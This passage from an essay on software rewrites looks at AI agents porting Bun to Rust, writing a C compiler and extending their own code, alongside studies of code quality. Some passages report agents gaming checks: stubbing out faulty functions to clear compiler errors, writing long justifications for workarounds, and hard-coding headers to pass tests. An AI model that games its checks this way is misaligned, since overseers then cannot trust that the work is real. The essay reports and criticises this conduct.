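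His main argument was that old code contains years of fixes that are recorded nowhere else. A simple function that displays a window may have grown to two pages, and programmers see a mess. But one of the extra lines may let the program install on a computer without Internet Explorer, and another may handle a user pulling out a floppy disk too early. Each bug may have taken weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was a single line. A team that starts from scratch has to find the bugs again, and has nothing new to sell in the meantime.

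Spolsky thought programmers judged old code too harshly because code is harder to read than to write. He also thought they could fix the problems they usually complained about without rewriting the whole program. They could correct badly placed module boundaries by moving code a little at a time, and they could rewrite slow code separately, since it usually makes up a small part of a program. The programmer Landley (2007) considered this mostly good advice in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, and noted that Linux kernel developers tend to convert old code into new code step by step.

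Replacing a program piece by piece keeps it usable, but the old and new parts have to work together in the meantime. If the shop's owner has replaced five of ten tightly coupled modules, there are 25 pairs of one old and one new module, and each pair may need temporary code to connect it. In the loosely coupled shop, the other nine modules only call the pricing module, so a programmer replacing it needs just one temporary connection, at its interface.

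Complete rewrites also tend to overrun because other people keep adding features to the old program. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* describes a team that expects to need nine months and then finds it has another six months of work. If each month of rewriting adds *r* months of work, a job first estimated at *W* months takes *W*/(1 − *r*) months in total. With *W* = 9 and *r* = 2/3, that is 27 months. If the company stops adding features after 15 months, four months of work remain and the rewrite takes 19 months in total.

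A rewriter working 30 times as fast would finish the original nine months of work in nine days. The old program would also change very little in that time, so the whole job would take 9.2 days instead of 27 months, which is about 88 times faster. If the people adding features to the old program also worked 30 times as fast, the job would take 27 days.

### Netscape, Firefox and the second-system effect

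In October 1998, seven months after Netscape made its browser's code public as Mozilla, the developers decided to abandon the old code for displaying pages and build the browser around a new engine. Netscape 6.0 came out in November 2000, almost three and a half years after version 4.0, and many users found it slow and unreliable.

By then Netscape belonged to AOL, which had agreed to buy it in November 1998. AOL disbanded the browser team in 2003 and ended support for the browser in 2008. In *Things We Still Do, Twenty Years Onward*, Sprengers (2022) thinks Netscape probably lost its advantage over Internet Explorer because of the delay. But Netscape was already losing users to Internet Explorer, which Microsoft gave away with Windows, and AOL agreed to buy the company only a month after the decision to rebuild. The rewrite is therefore a poor explanation for the company's loss of independence,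 though it may well have ended the browser's chance to recover.

The new code outlasted Netscape. The Mozilla Foundation, which took over the project in 2003, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004 using the new engine. By about 2010, Firefox accounted for between a quarter and a third of web use, depending on the count. The old code might not have supported such a recovery, since its first public version was less modular than Linux, but nobody can know how much gradual repair would have improved it.

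Brooks had described another danger of starting again in *The Mythical Man-Month*, which he called the second-system effect. People designing their first system know they lack experience, so they keep it simple and save their extra ideas for the next one. They then put all those ideas into the second system, which Brooks considered the most dangerous one a person ever designs. OS/360 was a second system for most of its designers, and he complained that it permanently used 26 bytes of scarce memory to handle 31 December in leap years, which he would have left to the computer's operator.

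Mozilla's developers may have made the same mistake. Their first browser came with an email program, a web page editor and a new system for drawing its own menus and buttons. Firefox began when a few of them tried to strip this down to just a browser.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig in a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, the model that did the translation.

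Sumner wanted to get rid of recurring memory bugs. A program should return any memory it borrows from the computer exactly once. If it never does, its memory use keeps growing, which programmers call a leak. If it uses the memory after returning it, it may crash. In Zig, programmers write the instruction to return memory wherever it is needed. Rust usually returns memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after returning it.

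Suppose a program uses a certain kind of resource in 200 places, and programmers have a 1% chance of forgetting the clean-up in each. The chance of at least one leak is then 87%. In Rust they can write the clean-up once, so adding another hundred uses creates no new chances to forget it.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. Under the guide, agents could not use several popular Rust libraries, because Bun handles files and network connections itself, and they had to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to make it compile. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.

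The first attempt at the full job failed within about two minutes, because agents sharing a copy of the code were shelving and undoing one another's changes. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the agents among four copies of the code. At the peak, 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections.

The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer caught the mistake. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of mistakes would together miss 9% if their misses were independent. Copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same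 mistakes, so the second reviewer may help less than this.

The structure of the old program caused more trouble. Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, so two files could rely on each other. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 units so that it would compile faster. If two units need each other, neither can compile first. Circular dependencies like these form the core in Sturtevant's method. Agents worked out where the code in each loop should go and moved it, which revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the agents worked through the errors between midnight and 11:30 a.m.

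Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing both within a few hours.

Bun's test suite was in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so it could test the Zig and Rust programs in the same way. On Linux it ran about 60,600 tests with 1.39 million checks. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were failing. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests. Translating the files took about two days, and getting the tests to pass took about five.

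The models' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and said the team would never have spent that long on it.

### Results and remaining faults

Sumner compared the last Zig version with a preview of the first Rust version:

| Measure | Zig, version 1.3.14 | Rust, version 1.4.0 |
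|---|---|---|
| Memory used after packaging a project 2,000 times | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |
| Size of the program on Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Requests per second, Bun's own web server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Time to build a sample web application | 13.6 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

By July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Bun's Zig code added a file to a list inside a check that the addition had worked. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of finished releases, so those releases never added the file, and automatic page updates sometimes broke. Test builds kept the check and worked normally.

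Rust also doesn't protect all of the new code. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" when it has to do something the compiler can't check, such as calling a library written in C. Bun's code had about 13,000 such markings, covering about 4% of its lines. Sumner expects this share to fall as the team rewrites the translated code in a more typical Rust style, though some unsafe code will remain because Bun uses C and C++ libraries.

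Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison checked this independently and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Sumner had earlier named 7 July as the release date, and Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several more dates that passed without a release. The port can't account for the whole delay, because version 1.4 also included many new features. Its count of 2,900 fixed issues also covers all work since version 1.3.0, not just the port.

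Development continued after the port. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reports 166 more fixed issues by 10 October and a new tool that checks TypeScript code for errors. This suggests that the team could still change the code after the translation, although two months is too short to see much decay.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, admits he doubted that AI could manage the port. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he objects to relying on the test suite. He asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code would catch the bugs in a million lines of new code.

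The record partly supports Kelley. The 19 regressions got past all 1.39 million checks. One came from a placeholder value that reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that agents had copied from the Zig code and the tests had never caught. Nineteen is a minimum, because Sumner published the count six weeks before the stable release.

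Still, a suite can be good at detecting changes in behaviour even if it is poor at finding rare memory errors. Nineteen regressions is about one per 28,000 lines of Zig, which is few for a translation of this size. The team had other evidence, including the compiler's checks, the paired reviews and two months of use in Claude Code. After the merge, it ran 11 rounds of security review and fed Bun's parsers 100 billion unusual inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

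Kelley's other main objection is that bugs disappear when engineers spend time removing them, whatever language they use, as the developers of the database TigerBeetle did with their Zig code. Some of Bun's improvements seem to have come from work that could also have been done in Zig. The Linux version shrank by 18 MB, but only 6.8 MB of that came from the initial port, and Sumner attributes even those 6.8 MB to overuse of one Zig feature in the old code. Sumner attributes the 2 to 5% gain in speed largely to optimising code across languages, which Kelley says Zig had always supported.

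The memory leaks fit Kelley's argument less well. Better leak-detection tools helped the team fix them, and it could have used such tools with Zig. But Sumner reports that the team had tried to fix the packaging leak in Zig and never merged the result, because without automatic clean-up they found it hard to be confident in the change. Effort might eventually have fixed the leaks in Zig, but the team would have had to repeat some of that work each time it added code that used memory in a new way.

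Kelley also noticed that Sumner gave no figures for compilation speed. Zig's own compiler, which has about 600,000 lines of code, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after an edit. If Bun now takes much longer than that, every later change will be slower to test, for agents as well as people.

### What the port reset

Sumner deliberately kept the old architecture, so anyone who understood a function in Zig can recognise it in Rust, often with the same comments. This avoided the second-system effect and most of the loss that Spolsky feared, since the agents translated the odd-looking bug fixes along with everything else. Spolsky's argument applies fully only to people who set the old code aside. Much of the rest of it concerns human difficulties, such as reading old code and going years without a new product.

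The port also kept most of the problems that came with the old architecture. It removed the circular dependencies between the new units and made one class of error much rarer, but a feature that required changing six files in Zig probably still requires changing six in Rust. If a program's growth slows because of links between its modules, a faithful port removes little of that slowdown.

A redesign could reset more of a system's complexity than a translation, but it is harder to check. In a guide to code migrations, Anthropic (2026) contrasts Bun with an internal tool. Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of the company's teams, moved the tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He gave the agents a design document instead of translation rules. They did the whole migration three times, and Krieger discarded the first two results and improved the instructions between runs.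 Brooks once advised teams to plan to throw one version away and later withdrew the advice as too simplistic, but discarding two versions is much easier to justify when each takes days.

Krieger had no ready-made test suite, so Claude wrote a program that ran seven realistic scenarios on the old and new versions and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and ran them for four nights, fixing what broke. The new tool takes two seconds to compile instead of about eight minutes per platform, but Anthropic does not report whether the redesign made later features easier to add.

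### GitHub's gradual port and van Deursen's doubts

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, used agents to replace its Copilot runtime piece by piece. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls behind GitHub's AI assistant. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, argues that such a large rewrite was unaffordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that moving the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 of model use.

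The team merged the new code in 128 parts and ran its existing end-to-end tests throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). For one part, 15 agents worked on separate branches. A bridge let the Rust and JavaScript code call each other (InfoQ, 2026, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*). Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code that somebody has to remove later. But it let GitHub publish 135 releases along the way (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*) while colleagues kept adding features.

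| Project | Approach | New code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Translate everything at once, same structure | About 780,000 lines | 11 days to merge, 109 to stable release |
| Krieger's tool | Redesign everything at once | 165,000 lines | A weekend, plus four nights of tests |
| Copilot runtime | Replace one component at a time | Over 800,000 lines | About 102 days, with releases throughout |

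Bun's port, measured up to its stable release, took about as long as GitHub's. The comparison is rough because Bun's team was also finishing other features, but it suggests that translating everything at once saved less time than the 11 days imply.

Jovanović writes that in GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program, an option that users still had to turn on. These gains are far larger than Bun's, probably because Zig was already a fast language. Jovanović points out that the popular story of one engineer and a team of agents leaves out the colleagues who connected the runtime to other products and reviewed the work, though no human read all 800,000 lines.

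In December 2025 Galen Hunt of Microsoft advertised a job with the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He wanted to eliminate all of Microsoft's C and C++ code by 2030, but later explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows. The software researcher Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it dangerously naive to suggest that AI would let a few engineers modernise a system of many millions of lines within months. Five months later Sumner roughly matched the slogan with a patch that added just over a million lines in 11 days.

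Van Deursen's doubts were mainly about governments, banks and other organisations with old systems in poor condition. He advised them to untangle dependencies, learn what the system is supposed to do, make its code more uniform, build thorough tests and allow old and new components to run side by side. Bun's team already had good tests and an engineer who knew the code well, but still had to untangle the circular dependencies before the new code would compile. Bun's success is therefore weak evidence of how a port would go without such preparation.

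Translation may no longer be the main expense. At Bun's price per line, translating a billion lines would cost about $310 million, which Microsoft could easily afford. Agents can also help prepare, as they did by building tests for Krieger's tool. But people would still have to decide which differences from the old system were mistakes.

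## A C compiler written by sixteen AI agents

Bun's agents translated a program that people had designed, so code that agents write from scratch is a better test of whether programs become harder to extend even without human forgetfulness or staff turnover. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 spend two weeks writing a compiler for C, the language that most of the Linux kernel is written in. He described the experiment in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

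The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents generated about 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished program. A line of code is usually about ten tokens long, so nearly all their output was reasoning, commands and code they later replaced.

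### Sixteen agents and one bug

Each agent had its own copy of the code. It started every session with no memory of earlier ones, so it first had to read notes that previous agents had left. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. The agents had no manager and could not message one another. Their changes often conflicted, but they could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

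This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task that the agents had no way to divide. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made little more progress than one agent would have. The delays that Brooks's law attributes to training and communication were not the cause, since the agents needed no training and held no meetings.

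Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to divide the work among the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files that the agents' compiler had compiled.

Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. An agent that compiles 100 random files with it will have one faulty file on average, usually a different one from the other agents. The agent can then find that file in about seven more builds by repeatedly halving the set of files.

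Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. A set of 2,000 files contains about two million pairs. A random selection of 100 files includes any given pair only about once in 400 builds. These faults come from interactions within the program, so any designer would have to find them, no matter how good its memory is.

### The limits of Opus 4.6

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke working code. Such tests protect the shared program, but an agent still has to find a change that passes them. If nine in ten attempts fail, each accepted change takes ten attempts on average.

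Carlini then tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes still frequently broke something. One limitation concerns the first stage of starting Linux on an x86 processor, which needs 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this stage. The programs it compiles also run slower than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

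This resembles a complexity brake, but Carlini gives no figures for how often changes failed or how much work they took at each stage. The last features may also have been the hardest.

The limit also depended on the model. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. If complexity stopped Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 got past that point. Opus 4.6's limit is therefore weak evidence of where a later model would stop, or whether it would stop at all.

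### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, read the agents' code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) compares their compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The first major set of changes laid out the whole architecture, which follows established compilers closely. Lattner found nothing new in the design, but was impressed that the agents had kept the architecture coherent across so many parts.

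The flaws suggested to Lattner that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build general solutions. One part of the compiler turns a program into assembly text, then reads that text back in to optimise it, instead of working on a more convenient internal form. Worse, the compiler couldn't read the system's own header files, which list the functions a library offers, so the agents had built in the headers they needed.

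A compiler with built-in headers can pass every test and still fail on a program that uses a different library. Each new library needs its own addition, whereas a compiler that reads headers properly handles them all. Lattner thought this flaw would keep the agents' compiler from working well beyond its test suite, and that its reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

### A kernel from a later model

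In October 2026 Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, released Ginux, a new kernel that can run programs made for Linux. A single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 139,000 lines in 11 days. Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) puts the cost at about $8,000, or 6 cents a line.

Ginux is larger than the compiler and cost less than half as much, but it is far from complete. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Ginux fully supports only 82 of the 375 requests that programs can make of Linux and partly supports another 245. It runs only in a virtual machine, and starting a real Linux distribution on it exposed bugs that the project's tests had missed.

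Kurtzer also directed the work much more closely than Carlini did, choosing the architecture and setting many checkpoints that the code had to pass. According to Huxiu, Kurtzer warned that many faults broke Linux's rules but still produced believable output, and that an unguided agent would produce code that ran but was poorly structured. Ginux therefore shows what a later model can build with an expert in charge, but not whether the model could keep extending the result without one.

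### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how agents' code changes as they extend it. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in all. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then extends it in every stage after that. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each later stage with the existing code but no memory of writing it.

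In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages require the tool to search five more languages. An agent that has scattered assumptions about Python through the program will have a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10 on McCabe's measure, where each function counts as

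complexity × √(lines of code)

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, which counts as 200, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4, which count as 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or 64%. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200/440, or 45%.

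Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

The table compares successive models from two companies with 473 Python projects written mostly by people.

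| Source of the code | Stages where all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Human projects | not tested | 34% | 19% |

OpenAI's newer models wrote much less eroded code than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models did not improve. None of the 15 models in the study passed every test at every stage of any problem. However, the scoring is strict, because a mistake in an early stage also counts against every later stage, and the agent gets no test results that would reveal the mistake.

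These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for users whose coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it, so newer models still do this sometimes.

Orlanski and colleagues also sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each human project. Between sampled points, erosion rose about five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human ones. This comparison is not very fair, because each stage of the agents' work adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a human commit may barely change a large one. A more informative result is that erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects, close to the half expected by chance.

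### Better prompts

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two other prompts on three of the GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other told the agent to write a plan first. The list of bad habits cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average, and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the prompts mostly made the code start out better, and it still got worse at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4, with the list of bad habits, ended with better code than it started with.

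Cleaner code did not make the agents more successful. When GPT 5.5 was given the list of bad habits, the share of stages where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted it from the requirements, or eight stages may be too few for good structure to improve the results.

This makes it harder to blame erosion for the agents' declining results. Across all models, the share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% in the first stage to 35.5% in the last, and the cost per stage rose 2.2-fold. The last stages may simply have been harder. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a well-organised version of the program just before the last stage and seeing whether it does better than with its own code.

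### Who checks the whole program?

A team of agents can also fail because each agent looks after only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

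The teams' programs usually missed more cases than the single agents' programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. The average gap across models was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, based partly on another model's reading of the agents' records.

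Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to document the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the remedy changed who was responsible but not the task.

A second task, a program that recommends news articles, gave weaker evidence. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, so more capable models did not consistently do worse in teams. Both tasks measured how agents weighed safety against cost, not how easy their code was to extend. But the same thing could happen in the shop's order system if ten agents each tested their own module and none placed a complete order.

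Much larger teams can work well if the parts are independent enough. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a new computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from Anthropic's earlier proof. One agent led the team, and the others claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. Early attempts at the first proof had failed because agents lost track of each other's work.

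A proof is easier to divide among agents than a compiler. A proved theorem stays proved whatever other agents add, as long as nobody changes the definitions it uses, but a new feature in a compiler can break an old one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly says that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use one another like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must work as long-lived equals.

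### Training, memory or the task

The agents' code may get worse because of how developers train the models. If training rewards a model for passing the tests on one task and then moves on to another, it doesn't reward habits that would make the next change easier. The compiler's built-in headers fit this explanation. So does the difference between companies, since successive OpenAI models wrote less eroded code on the same problems. But none of these studies trained a model on long sequences of changes to see whether its code stopped getting worse.

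Limited context is a plausible cause of the compiler's problems. Its code is about a million tokens long, assuming ten tokens a line, and every session began with an agent that had never seen it. Limited context is a poor explanation for much of the erosion in SlopCodeBench, where an agent could easily read all of a 240-line function and still added to it. But those agents had forgotten why they wrote the code the way they did, and a longer memory might have helped with that.

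Some of the difficulty came from the task itself, such as the pairs of files that failed only together. The task doesn't seem to explain the erosion, because when people extended hundreds of programs, erosion fell almost as often as it rose. They probably reduced it partly by restructuring old code. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to improve the compiler's design. Changes still often broke things, but two agents out of sixteen may have been too few.

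## What happens to projects that adopt coding agents

The agents in SlopCodeBench extended their own programs without human help. Most coding agents instead work in projects that people started and still maintain. Those people can reject bad changes, clean up the agent's code or stop using the agent. Several studies have followed such projects over time.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

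*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project's records. Most of the projects were small, and half had three or fewer contributors.

Projects change over time even without AI, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. To estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, He and colleagues matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that used the same programming language, had been similarly active and did not adopt Cursor. For example, if warnings about the code rose from 100 to 143 in adopting projects and from 100 to 110 in the matched projects, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 143/110, a 30% increase.

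In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than expected and added several times as many lines of code. After two months the gain had disappeared, but the effects on the code lasted. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults and poor style, rose by 30% on average. Complexity rose by 42% on a measure that, unlike McCabe's, gives extra weight to nested decisions.

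He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affected later work, using data from adopters and non-adopters. In their model, for a codebase of a given size, the number of lines added in a month is proportional to the previous month's complexity to the power −0.718. Doubling complexity multiplies output by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, apparently from calculating 2^0.718 − 1 instead.) The 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%.

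This is too small to explain why the gain disappeared. In the same model, using Cursor multiplied output by about 2.8, so complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its original level to cancel the gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Output did stay higher in months when developers were still editing the settings file, but people are also more likely to edit settings when they are busy with a project. The study is therefore some evidence that complexity slows later work, but weak evidence that it ended the gains from AI.

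### Autonomous agents and earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study agents that work more independently, such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents submit pull requests, sets of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The study separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

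| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents, no earlier AI tool | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted agents after an AI editor | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |

*Not statistically significant.

In projects new to AI, the gain in speed lasted for at least the six months the study followed them, even though complexity rose. Any slowdown from complexity had not yet cancelled the benefit of the agents.

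Projects that had already used an AI editor gained little from coding agents. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects already had most of the benefit of AI, and that more of their time went into reviewing and combining changes. They were also more popular and received more pull requests, so their maintainers may have been more cautious. The results for this group are less reliable because the researchers found only 73 similar projects to compare them with. Complexity was already higher than expected two months before the projects adopted agents, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

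### Written rules for agents

Some teams give their agents files of written rules, such as coding standards or instructions for running the tests. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared Agarwal's projects with and without such files. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 27% in those with rules and 53% in those without, and warnings rose by 14% and 24% respectively. Projects with rules did not seem to work more slowly as a result, since their commits increased slightly less but they added more lines.

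The difference in complexity between projects with and without rules may be due to chance. If the two estimates were independent, a gap this large would occur nearly one time in five even if rules made no difference, given the margins of error. Projects with rules were also more popular, and their developers may have been more careful or used better models. Fewer than 4% of the projects with rules in this group had written them before the month they adopted agents, so some teams may have added rules because they were already having problems. Rules could plausibly help agents as documentation helps new programmers, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for further research.

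### Flaws that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual changes. It scanned code before and after 302,600 commits that developers had labelled as written with AI, and found 484,366 new flaws. All of them came from about one in eleven commits, which introduced an average of 17.5 flaws each. Almost 90% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but usually don't break it.

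The AI-written commits also repaired old code. They removed about 440,000 code smells and added about 433,000, so they left the code very slightly cleaner by this measure. They did worse on more serious problems, introducing about 1.5 times as many security flaws as they fixed. About four fifths of the errors that could make a program fail came from using a name the code never defined. An automatic check can catch many of these before anyone merges the change.

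About 23% of the flaws were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for flaws more than nine months old and those less than three months old, which suggests that developers tend to fix flaws early or not at all. However, Liu and colleagues also counted a flaw as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file. They did not compare AI-written commits with human ones, and earlier research they cite found that flaws in human code often linger too.

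Large projects may benefit in ways that these counts miss. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) followed 1,091 open-source Python projects as AI tools spread. In small and medium-sized projects, technical debt in the code itself began to build up faster. In large ones it stayed stable, and architectural debt, which usually means problems in how a program's main parts fit together, fell faster than before, though design debt rose. The study compares trends before and after AI tools spread, so other changes during those years may have contributed. Still, if AI tools mainly made large programs more tangled, architectural debt would probably have risen.

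### What the warnings measure

SonarQube's warnings are only a rough guide to how hard a program is to change. A warning may be a false alarm, and a program can have few warnings but badly placed module boundaries. Complexity scores are meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand, and the same code may be easier or harder for an agent.

Total warnings also rise as a program grows. If developers add 3,000 lines of the same quality to a program with 10,000 lines and 500 warnings, the total rises by 30%, to 650, but there are still five warnings per 100 lines. He and colleagues think growth explains much of the increase they found. When they allowed more fully for changes in program size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. In their model, 9% more complexity would reduce later output by only about 6%.

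Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, found that the amount of code almost perfectly predicted structural flaws in programs written by teams of agents. They interpret this as quality declining as programs grow. But if they counted total flaws rather than flaws per line, the count would rise with program size even if the newer code were as good as the old.

Comparing human and AI solutions to the same problem would be more informative. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents fix issues that people resolved before 2021. The agents will start from the code as it was just before the human fix, and the researchers will compare the two versions.

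### Can other people extend the code?

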